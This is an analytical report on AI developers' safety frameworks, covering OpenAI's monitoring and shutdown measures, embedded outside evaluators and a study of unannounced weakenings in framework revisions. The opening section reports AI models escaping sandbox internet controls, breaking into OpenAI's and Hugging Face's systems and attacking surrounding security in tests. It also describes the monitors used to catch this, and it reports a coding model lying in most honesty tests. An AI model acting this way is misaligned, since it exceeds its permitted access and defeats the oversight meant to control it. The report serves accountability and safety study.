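OpenAI made its safety practices much stricter in the second half of 2026 but did not change its Preparedness Framework. The changes began after an accident in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week later.

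OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The framework doesn't require a pause after an incident, so OpenAI did more than it had promised.

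OpenAI's next steps were closer to what its framework required. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would work with government agencies to test the model, although its 2025 framework had dropped an explicit promise of government access.

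Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, which is mostly right. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never plans to release it. But that requirement begins when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI acted 25 days before it decided that Astra had reached it.

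OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra and continued training and tests that met the new requirements. If it had classified Astra as Critical on 7 August, its promise to halt development at that level might have required it to stop more. How much a developer has to stop can depend on when it decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for research:

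1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one).
2. If they find something suspicious, larger automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

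OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Before the incident, it monitored only some of this work. The framework requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated Sol only as High, so the new rule goes further than the framework. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

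In the same post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. It said its new approach "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, which suggests the revision will add commitments. But OpenAI gave no date and didn't say which of the new practices would become commitments.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence was a test, based on the July incident, that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test for Astra and similar models that can block employees from using a model.

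On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates web names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

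Detection was far faster than in July. But if this was an alert of the most serious kind, stopping the work took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed in August. That time limit appears only in a blog post, so exceeding it wouldn't breach the Preparedness Framework.

By November, OpenAI had changed how it stops a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that work now pauses automatically if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires one safety review before employees use a model outside the research environment and another before release. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

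These practices partly make up for the thresholds OpenAI dropped in April 2025 for abilities such as self-replication and resisting shutdown. Its monitors now check for some of the behaviour that makes those abilities dangerous, including unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. The monitors can stop a model that misbehaves, but under the framework such abilities still wouldn't delay a release. The new practices also don't affect the competitor clause OpenAI added in 2025.

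OpenAI could drop many of these practices without amending its framework or publishing a changelog, and their cost gives it a reason to. A court could make them harder to drop. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, and that the state wanted an order requiring safeguards.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

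Although neither framework requires it, both companies have recently let outsiders work inside them to examine their models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment that frontier AI companies made in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

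OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
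| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

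The assessors have some protection against interference. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the assessment and will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

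OpenAI still controls much of the process. It approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides whether they get more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an unreleased research model was central to the July incident. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report.

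Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they don't meet this pledge. Transluce's description of its access supports that view, though OpenAI may still meet the pledge, since it and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Because the pledge was never part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deliver less than Altman promised without amending the framework.

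Transluce's work also partly replaces a promise OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025, to have its evaluations independently audited. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it won't check, for example, whether OpenAI correctly placed a model below the High threshold for biological weapons.

OpenAI can let these assessments end without cancelling them, because Transluce's finishes in January and Apollo Research's after four months. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is also outside its policy, which Anthropic last amended in July, three months before announcing the arrangement.

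## Changelogs, redlines and unannounced changes

Meta's 2026 framework is at least 44 pages long, and few readers will compare it line by line with the version it replaced. Most rely on the revision account, the developer's statement of what changed. If the developer leaves a change out of that account, the change is still public, but readers can't tell from the new text alone that a sentence was removed.

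### Four forms of revision account

Zhu sorted the accounts of all nineteen revisions into four forms. The table shows what each form might look like if Heron's developer changed "Outside experts will test the safeguards" to "Our staff will test the safeguards".

| Form | Revisions | What the developer might publish | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | 5 | The framework with "Outside experts" crossed out and "Our staff" inserted | The exact words that changed, among all the other edits |
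| Itemised list | 6 | An entry such as "Revised the testing of safeguards" | The subject, and sometimes whether the rule became looser |
| Narrative | 4 | A blog post about making tests faster and more flexible | The developer's reasons and the general theme |
| None | 4 | Only the new framework | Nothing, unless the reader compares the versions |

Anthropic published all five redlines, and xAI made all four revisions that came with no account of the changes. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft published lists of changes. Google explained two revisions in blog posts and listed the changes in the third.

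Lists of changes can differ a lot in quality. Meta quoted both the old and the new rule for high-risk models in its list, so readers can see exactly what changed. Microsoft described the change to its review interval as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the interval had become longer.

### What a redline shows and what it leaves out

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 of its policy in a redline, an entry on its policy page and a changelog at the end of the policy. The page entry describes "two minor updates" and some smaller edits for style and clarity. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists three points. Zhu traced 61 commitments through this revision and found that five had materially changed. The redline marks all five, but the page entry and changelog clearly identify only three.

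One of the other two changes concerns internal feedback on Risk Reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would give comprehensive feedback on a draft. In version 3.1, it promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and no longer requires the reviewers to be separate. The changelog lists this change as "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports", which doesn't show whether the commitment was strengthened or weakened.

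Neither written account mentions the remaining change, which affects which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 replaces that comparison with one to the models in a previous Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic has reported on an internal model more dangerous than any it has released, then builds a second that is just as dangerous. Version 3.0 would have required a report to cover the second model, but version 3.1 may not, because the second model adds no risks beyond those of the first. Version 3.1 would still require coverage if Anthropic used the second model for large-scale autonomous research.

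The new rule can also be stricter. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model after its latest Risk Report, the old rule would not cover an internal model that only matches the released one, but the new rule could.

The redline shows that Anthropic replaced one comparison with another, but readers have to work through cases like these to find out what the replacement does. Anthropic never states the direction of either change. Version 3.1 also requires the company to record differences from the previous version in the changelog, where the only words that could cover the new comparison are "minor edits for style or clarity".

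Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been hard to use, since it is mostly crossed-out paragraphs followed by new ones, but it would have shown readers every deleted promise. Outsiders filled some of the gap. Williams and Freund published a guide to the changes, and *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions* describes a website that shows the versions next to each other. The site's creator read them all in a little over an hour and saw a clear shift in tone from commitments to something more like a reporting policy.

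### The silent revision rate

Zhu measured how much developers leave out of their accounts of revisions. The study collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including nine that replaced an earlier file under the same label and three Korean-language texts from Naver. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded each commitment by the rules for material changes. Eight of the pairs have a revision account, and the four without one are all from xAI.

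For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Three changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy illustrate the possible answers:

- **Announced.** Anthropic dropped its promise to delete model weights it couldn't secure. Its announcement didn't mention weights, but it explained that the company was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu accepts a statement about a group of commitments if it is specific enough for a reader to find them and gives the right direction.
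- **Partly announced.** Anthropic dropped the requirement to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It announced the new schedule for Risk Reports, but not the end of the old trigger.
- **Silent.** Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and didn't mention this at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because a partly announced change could reasonably count on either side. Let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number silent:

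- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- Lenient rate = *S* / *M*

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its safety framework in April 2025. It announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is 0.57 (24 / 42) if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 0.24 (10 / 42) if they don't (the lenient rate). The new competitor clause counts as announced because OpenAI listed it in its changelog. The 10 changes OpenAI did not announce include footnote 6, on models derived from other models, and the removal of the explicit promise of government access.

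Some outsiders noticed the gaps at once. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* advised readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes because it "is incomplete". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are among the models footnote 6 covers. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and noted that the company didn't strictly have to.

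### How much developers announced

Across the eight revisions with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

| Revision | Form | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
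| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

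xAI's revisions don't appear because there is no account to compare with the text. That treats the company kindly. If Zhu had counted xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the overall strict rate would have been 71%.

One of the unannounced changes was the weakening of Anthropic's pause commitment in version 2.0. In the changelog, Anthropic described itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The company could argue that its interim measures counted as adequate, but readers couldn't tell from the changelog that the commitment had changed.

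The strict rate was 70% for the three revisions with narrative accounts and 61% for the five with lists. Zhu checked whether chance could explain the gap by considering all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narratives. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13% of them, so the study doesn't establish that lists are better.

Length didn't help much either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and has a strict rate of 67%, while Google's 358-word list for version 3.1 has a rate of 48%. Zhu found that accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the rate always fell as the number of items rose). But the correlation almost disappears, at −0.13, when items are counted per material change. Google and Microsoft both published six items, and their rates were the lowest and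 highest of the eight.

### Weakenings and tightenings

Developers announced tightenings more clearly than weakenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, compared with 52% of tightenings (28 of 54), an odds ratio of 2.12. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if direction made no difference (*p* = 0.022).

On the lenient measure, developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of tightenings entirely unmentioned, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.74). They were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a tightening, but less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger.

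The strict result is also less secure than its *p*-value suggests, because the test treats all 241 changes as independent. Changes in the same revision share an account and probably an author. Zhu warns that such a test overstates precision when comparing narratives with lists, and the same problem applies here. In the study's favour, weakenings were silent more often than tightenings in seven of the eight revisions. But some of those comparisons rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two tightenings, and the gap for Anthropic's version 3.0 was only two percentage points.

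Much of the overall gap comes from Google. In its two revisions, Google clearly announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 tightenings. Without Google, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for tightenings. The study is therefore good evidence that Google announces weakenings less often than tightenings, but much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole does.

### How reliable the figures are

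Zhu is the only person who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass using the codebook. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and a sample of 45 from the rest, and changed one entry in the sample. Claude later repeated the first pass in three new runs, and Zhu re-examined all 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing codes. New instances of Claude then coded those entries without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

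The coders agreed well about whether a change was material, but less well about whether the developer had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. On the 33 where a developer's account could have announced a change, their alphas against Zhu's codes were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On the same sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes.

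Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, which determines the strict rate. The lenient rate depends on whether a change was partly announced or silent. The models agreed with Zhu on that distinction in 94% of cases, but Zhu's own judgments about it changed a great deal during the study. The re-examination moved about 80 changes from silent to partly announced and lowered the lenient rate from 53% to close to its final 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems safe to conclude that developers fail to identify a large share of their changes clearly, but the share they don't mention at all is much less certain.

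The models that classified the changes were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude favoured Anthropic, but others could test for this by using Zhu's published coding materials with human coders or another company's model.

The figures also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer changes five commitments in one section and clearly announces only one of the changes, the other four count as silent on the strict measure. Zhu repeated the calculation with whole sections, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. That lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The lower figures are better for a reader who only wants to know which sections to reread, while someone who cares about a particular promise needs the higher ones.

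No similar study exists of other regulated documents, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

### Why developers leave changes out

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, the idea that work in a large organisation is so specialised that no one inside sees the whole. Diane Vaughan used it to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. By this explanation, the people who write a safety framework's changelog know the main purposes of the revision but not every sentence that changed. They would write "less prescriptive safeguard requirements" and leave readers to find the individual promises that changed.

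The other explanation is decoupling, in which what an organisation formally presents differs from what it does. A company might present its framework to outsiders as steadily improving while it loosens the rules that get in its way. Zhu argues that decoupling better explains why weakenings go unannounced more often than tightenings, because structural secrecy gives no reason to expect a difference between the two. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to conceal, since the people who write changelogs may simply be most enthusiastic about the new practices they helped to create.

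Structural secrecy explains more of the evidence than decoupling does. A third of all changes were partly announced, as one would expect if people describe a revision theme by theme. Decoupling mainly explains the gap between weakenings and tightenings, which is small outside Google and absent on the lenient measure. Developers also announced some of their least flattering changes, including Meta's removal of "Do not release", OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause training. This is only modest evidence against decoupling, because journalists and researchers would probably have noticed those changes anyway.

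A simpler reason for the gap may be that people who loosen a rule usually think they are correcting it, so they describe the change in neutral words such as "adjusting" or "sharpened". People who tighten a rule have no reason to avoid the word "stronger". When OpenAI announced its April 2025 revision, it promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks in practice but did not mention many of the weakenings.

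### Replaced files and missing versions

The silent revision rate covers only changes between versions with different labels, so it misses changes that a developer makes by replacing a file without changing the label. Most of the nine replacements Zhu found were harmless. Anthropic added a link, Microsoft repaired garbled characters and Google corrected the spelling of a contributor's name. Only Meta's replacement contained material changes, to the scope of its framework and to its trigger for refusing to release a model, and Meta published no account of them.

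After even one such replacement, two people can cite version 1.1 of Meta's framework, disagree about whether it covers a model that only matches the frontier, and both be right about the copy they have. When Google corrected a link in its framework in March 2025, it avoided this problem by recording the correction on a page added to the file. Zhu's solution is to publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If a developer alters even one character, the hash changes, and anyone with an old copy can tell which text they have.

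Anthropic's compliance document has the opposite problem. Anthropic labels and lists its versions but no longer provides the old texts. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic reports that it "revised risk tiers" in all four risk categories to fit its evolving view of the threats. It doesn't say whether the tiers became easier or harder to reach, and outsiders can't tell without the earlier text. The July entry is more useful because it refers readers to the new automated-research threshold in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy. Every version of that policy is still online, so readers can see how the threshold changed there.

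Anthropic has made stronger promises about the record of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its policy commits it to keeping past roadmaps online and to discussing changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. Anthropic also writes that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. In April 2026, it reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects on security and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Readers can compare the old goal with the new ones and judge whether Anthropic has become less ambitious.

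### Outside monitoring

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that it tracks both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. In one of its cases, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing a framework that set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK tests. The model lied in 71.9% of them, and xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A changelog wouldn't have revealed this, because the framework's text hadn't changed.

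Watchdogs also find edits to commitments outside the frameworks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the Midas Project noticed Anthropic had deleted several pledges from its transparency hub. The company had made them together with the US government in 2023, and they included sharing information about managing AI risks. The pledges weren't part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so there was no reason to list them in its changelog.

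Zhu describes Watchtower as the closest existing effort to the study, but points out that it has no defined measure or reliability checks. Watchtower can alert people to an important edit much sooner than an academic study can, but it can't show how common such edits are because it collects notable cases and leaves out ordinary ones.

Software can do some of this work. Open Terms Archive has checked the terms of twelve generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, though its collection may not include safety frameworks. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* lists safety frameworks among the documents it tracks across 59 AI platforms. Checks as frequent as Open Terms Archive's would probably have caught xAI's quick removal of "AISI". But software that detects changed words, like a redline, doesn't show whether the developer now has to do less, so a person still has to work that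 out.

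## Whether frameworks have weakened or tightened on balance

Catching individual edits doesn't show which way frameworks are moving overall. There are three simple descriptions of the overall pattern, and each could turn out to be false:

- **Ratchet.** A developer makes its commitments stricter but never looser. One clear weakening refutes this.
- **Erosion.** Each revision leaves the developer bound to less. A revision that tightens more than it weakens refutes this for that developer.
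- **Mixed change.** Developers loosen and tighten in similar proportions. Suppose this is false if more than 60% of changes go the same way.

The 60% limit is arbitrary, but without some limit "mixed" would describe any record that contains a change of each kind.

### Changes to existing commitments

The ratchet fails at once. By Zhu's count, each of the seven developers that have revised their frameworks weakened at least nine commitments.

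Across twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 80%) were weakenings, including removals and relocations. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions, although one of those, xAI's of February 2025, contained only one material change. The other three were Meta's revision, Google's of April 2026 and a small one by xAI.

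No single developer accounts for the result. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the share of weakenings to 67%, and leaving out any other developer gives between 73% and 78%. If each developer counts equally, the average is 71%. Weakenings would still make up 58% of the total even if every commitment that moved in both directions counted as a tightening. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because changes within one revision aren't independent.

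By this count, mixed change is also false. Erosion is harder to test because it needs a sequence of revisions, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each made only one. Google's record refutes erosion, since Google tightened more commitments than it weakened in April 2026. xAI's record refutes it only narrowly, through a revision that tightened three commitments and weakened one. The revisions before and after that one weakened 17 and 24 commitments, respectively.

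Anthropic's record fits erosion best. By Zhu's count, the company weakened 47 commitments and tightened ten in version 2.0, weakened 56 and tightened four in version 3.0, and weakened four and tightened none in version 3.1. Zhu didn't trace Anthropic's other five revisions. At least one of them, version 3.2, included a tightening change, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review.

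Counting only changes also leaves out the commitments that stayed the same. Zhu followed 536 commitments from an old version to a new one and found that developers weakened 43%, tightened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged. Some revisions changed far more than others. Only nine of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy remained materially unchanged in version 3.0, compared with 27 of Microsoft's 40 in its revision.

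### New commitments

The 75% figure excludes 173 additions. If each addition counts as much as a tightening, weakenings fall to 48% of all material changes, and the changes are best described as mixed. Weakenings would then make up most of the changes in six revisions instead of nine.

The 75% figure includes commitments that developers deleted but not those they added, which biases it only slightly. In the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu coded 148 commitments as weakened, 31 as removed, eight as relocated and 54 as tightened. Counting only the weakened and tightened commitments, 148 of 202, or 73%, were weakened. Developers also added 151 commitments in these revisions, almost five for each one they removed, so their frameworks came to cover more even as many of the older commitments became looser.

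Whether that leaves a developer committed to less depends on how much an addition counts. Let *W* be the number of weakenings, *T* the number of tightenings and *A* the number of additions. If a weakening and a tightening count equally, the tightenings and additions together offset the weakenings when each addition counts as (*W* − *T*) / *A* of a tightening. For Microsoft, that is (9 − 4) / 8, or about 0.6. The table gives this value for each developer.

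| Developer | Weakened | Tightened | Added | Weakened, without additions | Weakened, with additions | Value of an addition at which the sides balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 71% | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | 88% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 46% | 0.8 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 43% | 0.6 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | 65% | 49% | 0.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 16 | 19 | 59% | 40% | 0.4 |
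| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 14% | Already tightened |
| All seven | 230 | 76 | 173 | 75% | 48% | 0.9 |

Zhu's tables show either 16 or 17 tightenings for Google, and the lower figure matches the published total. The count of Naver's additions is too high, because only an English summary of its 2024 framework survives, and some of the commitments counted as new may have been in the original.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, weakenings outweigh everything else unless an average addition is worth about two or three ordinary changes. For Google, the break-even value is less than half an ordinary change. Many additions are probably minor, but Google's threshold for harmful manipulation and Anthropic's Risk Reports are each worth much more than a typical edit, so an average obscures large differences between additions. Williams and Freund took a mixed view of Anthropic's version 3.0, noting that the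 company had dropped its pause commitment without lowering its existing safeguards. Counting only the 56 weakenings and four tightenings would lead to a much harsher verdict.

### Meta's revision under different weights

Meta's framework looks stricter after its 2026 revision, whether or not additions are counted. The company tightened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11. When additions are included, 70 of the 81 changes (86%) commit Meta to more.

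But one of the 11 weakenings removed the "Do not release" rule for high-risk models, and counting all changes equally gives that the same weight as a longer gap between review meetings. The next table gives the rule's removal a larger weight and leaves every other change at 1. Each cell compares weakenings with tightenings.

| Weight of the release rule | Without additions | With additions |
|---|---|---|
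| 1 | 11 to 13, tightened | 11 to 70, tightened |
| 3 | 13 to 13, level | 13 to 70, tightened |
| 10 | 20 to 13, weakened | 20 to 70, tightened |
| 100 | 110 to 13, weakened | 110 to 70, weakened |

If additions aren't counted, the verdict changes once the release rule counts for more than three ordinary changes, which many people would accept. If additions are counted, the rule has to count for more than 60. Someone who thinks a framework exists to stop dangerous releases could still reasonably give it that much weight, since better tests achieve little if a bad result doesn't hold back a release. Someone else could reply that a ban on release is only as good as the tests that trigger it, and that Meta now has to produce strong evidence about its safeguards, which it didn't before.

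Weighting the changes can also favour the developer. Suppose Heron's developer weakens three reporting rules and adds a promise to stop training if its safeguards fail. If every change counts equally, the framework has weakened on balance, by three changes to one. If the promise counts as much as ten reporting rules, the framework has tightened, by ten to three.

Counting every change equally also involves weighting, because the result depends on how the text is divided. For example, Anthropic's promises to pause training and to delete model weights counted as two losses because they were in separate sentences. Zhu's coding sheet records whether each change affected scope, consequences or something else, so other researchers could apply several weightings and publish all the results.

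### SaferAI's scores

Staff at SaferAI, the French nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues worked, have rated frameworks since October 2024. A developer gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). These ratings measure how good a document is, so additions automatically earn credit.

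Stelling and colleagues rescored two frameworks after revisions in 2025 and listed the changes that lowered particular scores. xAI lost marks on outside verification, auditing, escalation and information sharing. In February it had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but in August it said only that it "may" do so. Google lost marks on safeguard monitoring, thresholds, risk tolerance and oversight. Among other changes, it merged two cyberattack thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one vaguer threshold.

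These lists cover only losses, so they show that the revisions made the frameworks worse in some ways, but not that they made them worse overall. For the same two revisions, Zhu counted 34 weakenings, 17 tightenings and 15 additions.

Scores for a whole area of a framework allow a fairer test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives scores from July 2025, before either revision, on the same risk governance criteria that Stelling and colleagues later used. Three of the companies hadn't revised their frameworks between the two rounds of scoring, so their scores show how much results vary even when a framework stays the same.

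| Developer | Revised between the two scores? | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | 23% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 16% | 12% |
| OpenAI | No | 38% | 35% |
| Anthropic | No | 48% | 49% |
| Meta | No | 15% | 15% |

xAI's fall of seven points is larger than the variation among companies that changed nothing. Google's fall of four points is hardly distinguishable from OpenAI's three, even though Google had stopped naming its three councils. The comparison covers only governance, so it can't show the effect of Google's looser thresholds.

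SaferAI's earlier results are harder to interpret. TIME reported in July 2025 that Anthropic (35%) and Google DeepMind (20%) had both scored lower than in October 2024. Semafor wrote that Google's earlier score was twice Meta's, which would put it at about 28%. Anthropic's score fell partly because the company excluded more insiders from its security standard days before it released its Claude 4 models. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, called this "very bad process".

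However, SaferAI had made its method more detailed between the two rounds, and its researchers told TIME that this explained some of the differences. The falls in score therefore can't show how much either framework had weakened. Meta rose from 14% to 22% and xAI from 0% to 18%, but neither had published a framework by October 2024, so their gains reflect the publication of a first framework rather than the tightening of an existing one.

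### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts in AI and AI governance reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each graded only the areas that matched their expertise, using the weights they thought right, and the institute averaged the grades.

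The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

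The finding about all four companies concerns only one kind of promise. The detailed comments on OpenAI, Google and Meta come from a single reviewer, so they don't show that seven experts independently agreed. The frameworks themselves support the finding for Anthropic and Meta, and partly support it for OpenAI, which added a competitor clause but still promises to halt development at the Critical level. The case against Google is less clear. Stelling and colleagues criticise its provision on marginal risk, but they don't include a dropped promise to pause among the five changes they list for version 3.0.

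The institute's grades for safety frameworks rose during the same period. The table compares them with the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C |
| Meta | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

Meta and xAI had not published frameworks when the earlier grades were given, but the other three companies had. OpenAI's grade rose from D- to C+ while, by Zhu's count, it weakened 30 commitments and tightened two.

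Some of the rise may come from changes to the index's indicators and panel since 2024. The rest could be real without contradicting Zhu, because a reviewer can give a better grade to a longer framework that analyses more threats and describes more procedures, even if the developer has loosened many of its old promises. The grades also can't isolate the effect of one revision. For example, Meta's improved grade covers both its first framework and the 2026 rewrite.

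### Which conclusions depend on the measure

These measures overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, and several of the examples that guided Zhu's coding come from Stelling and colleagues' analysis of Google.

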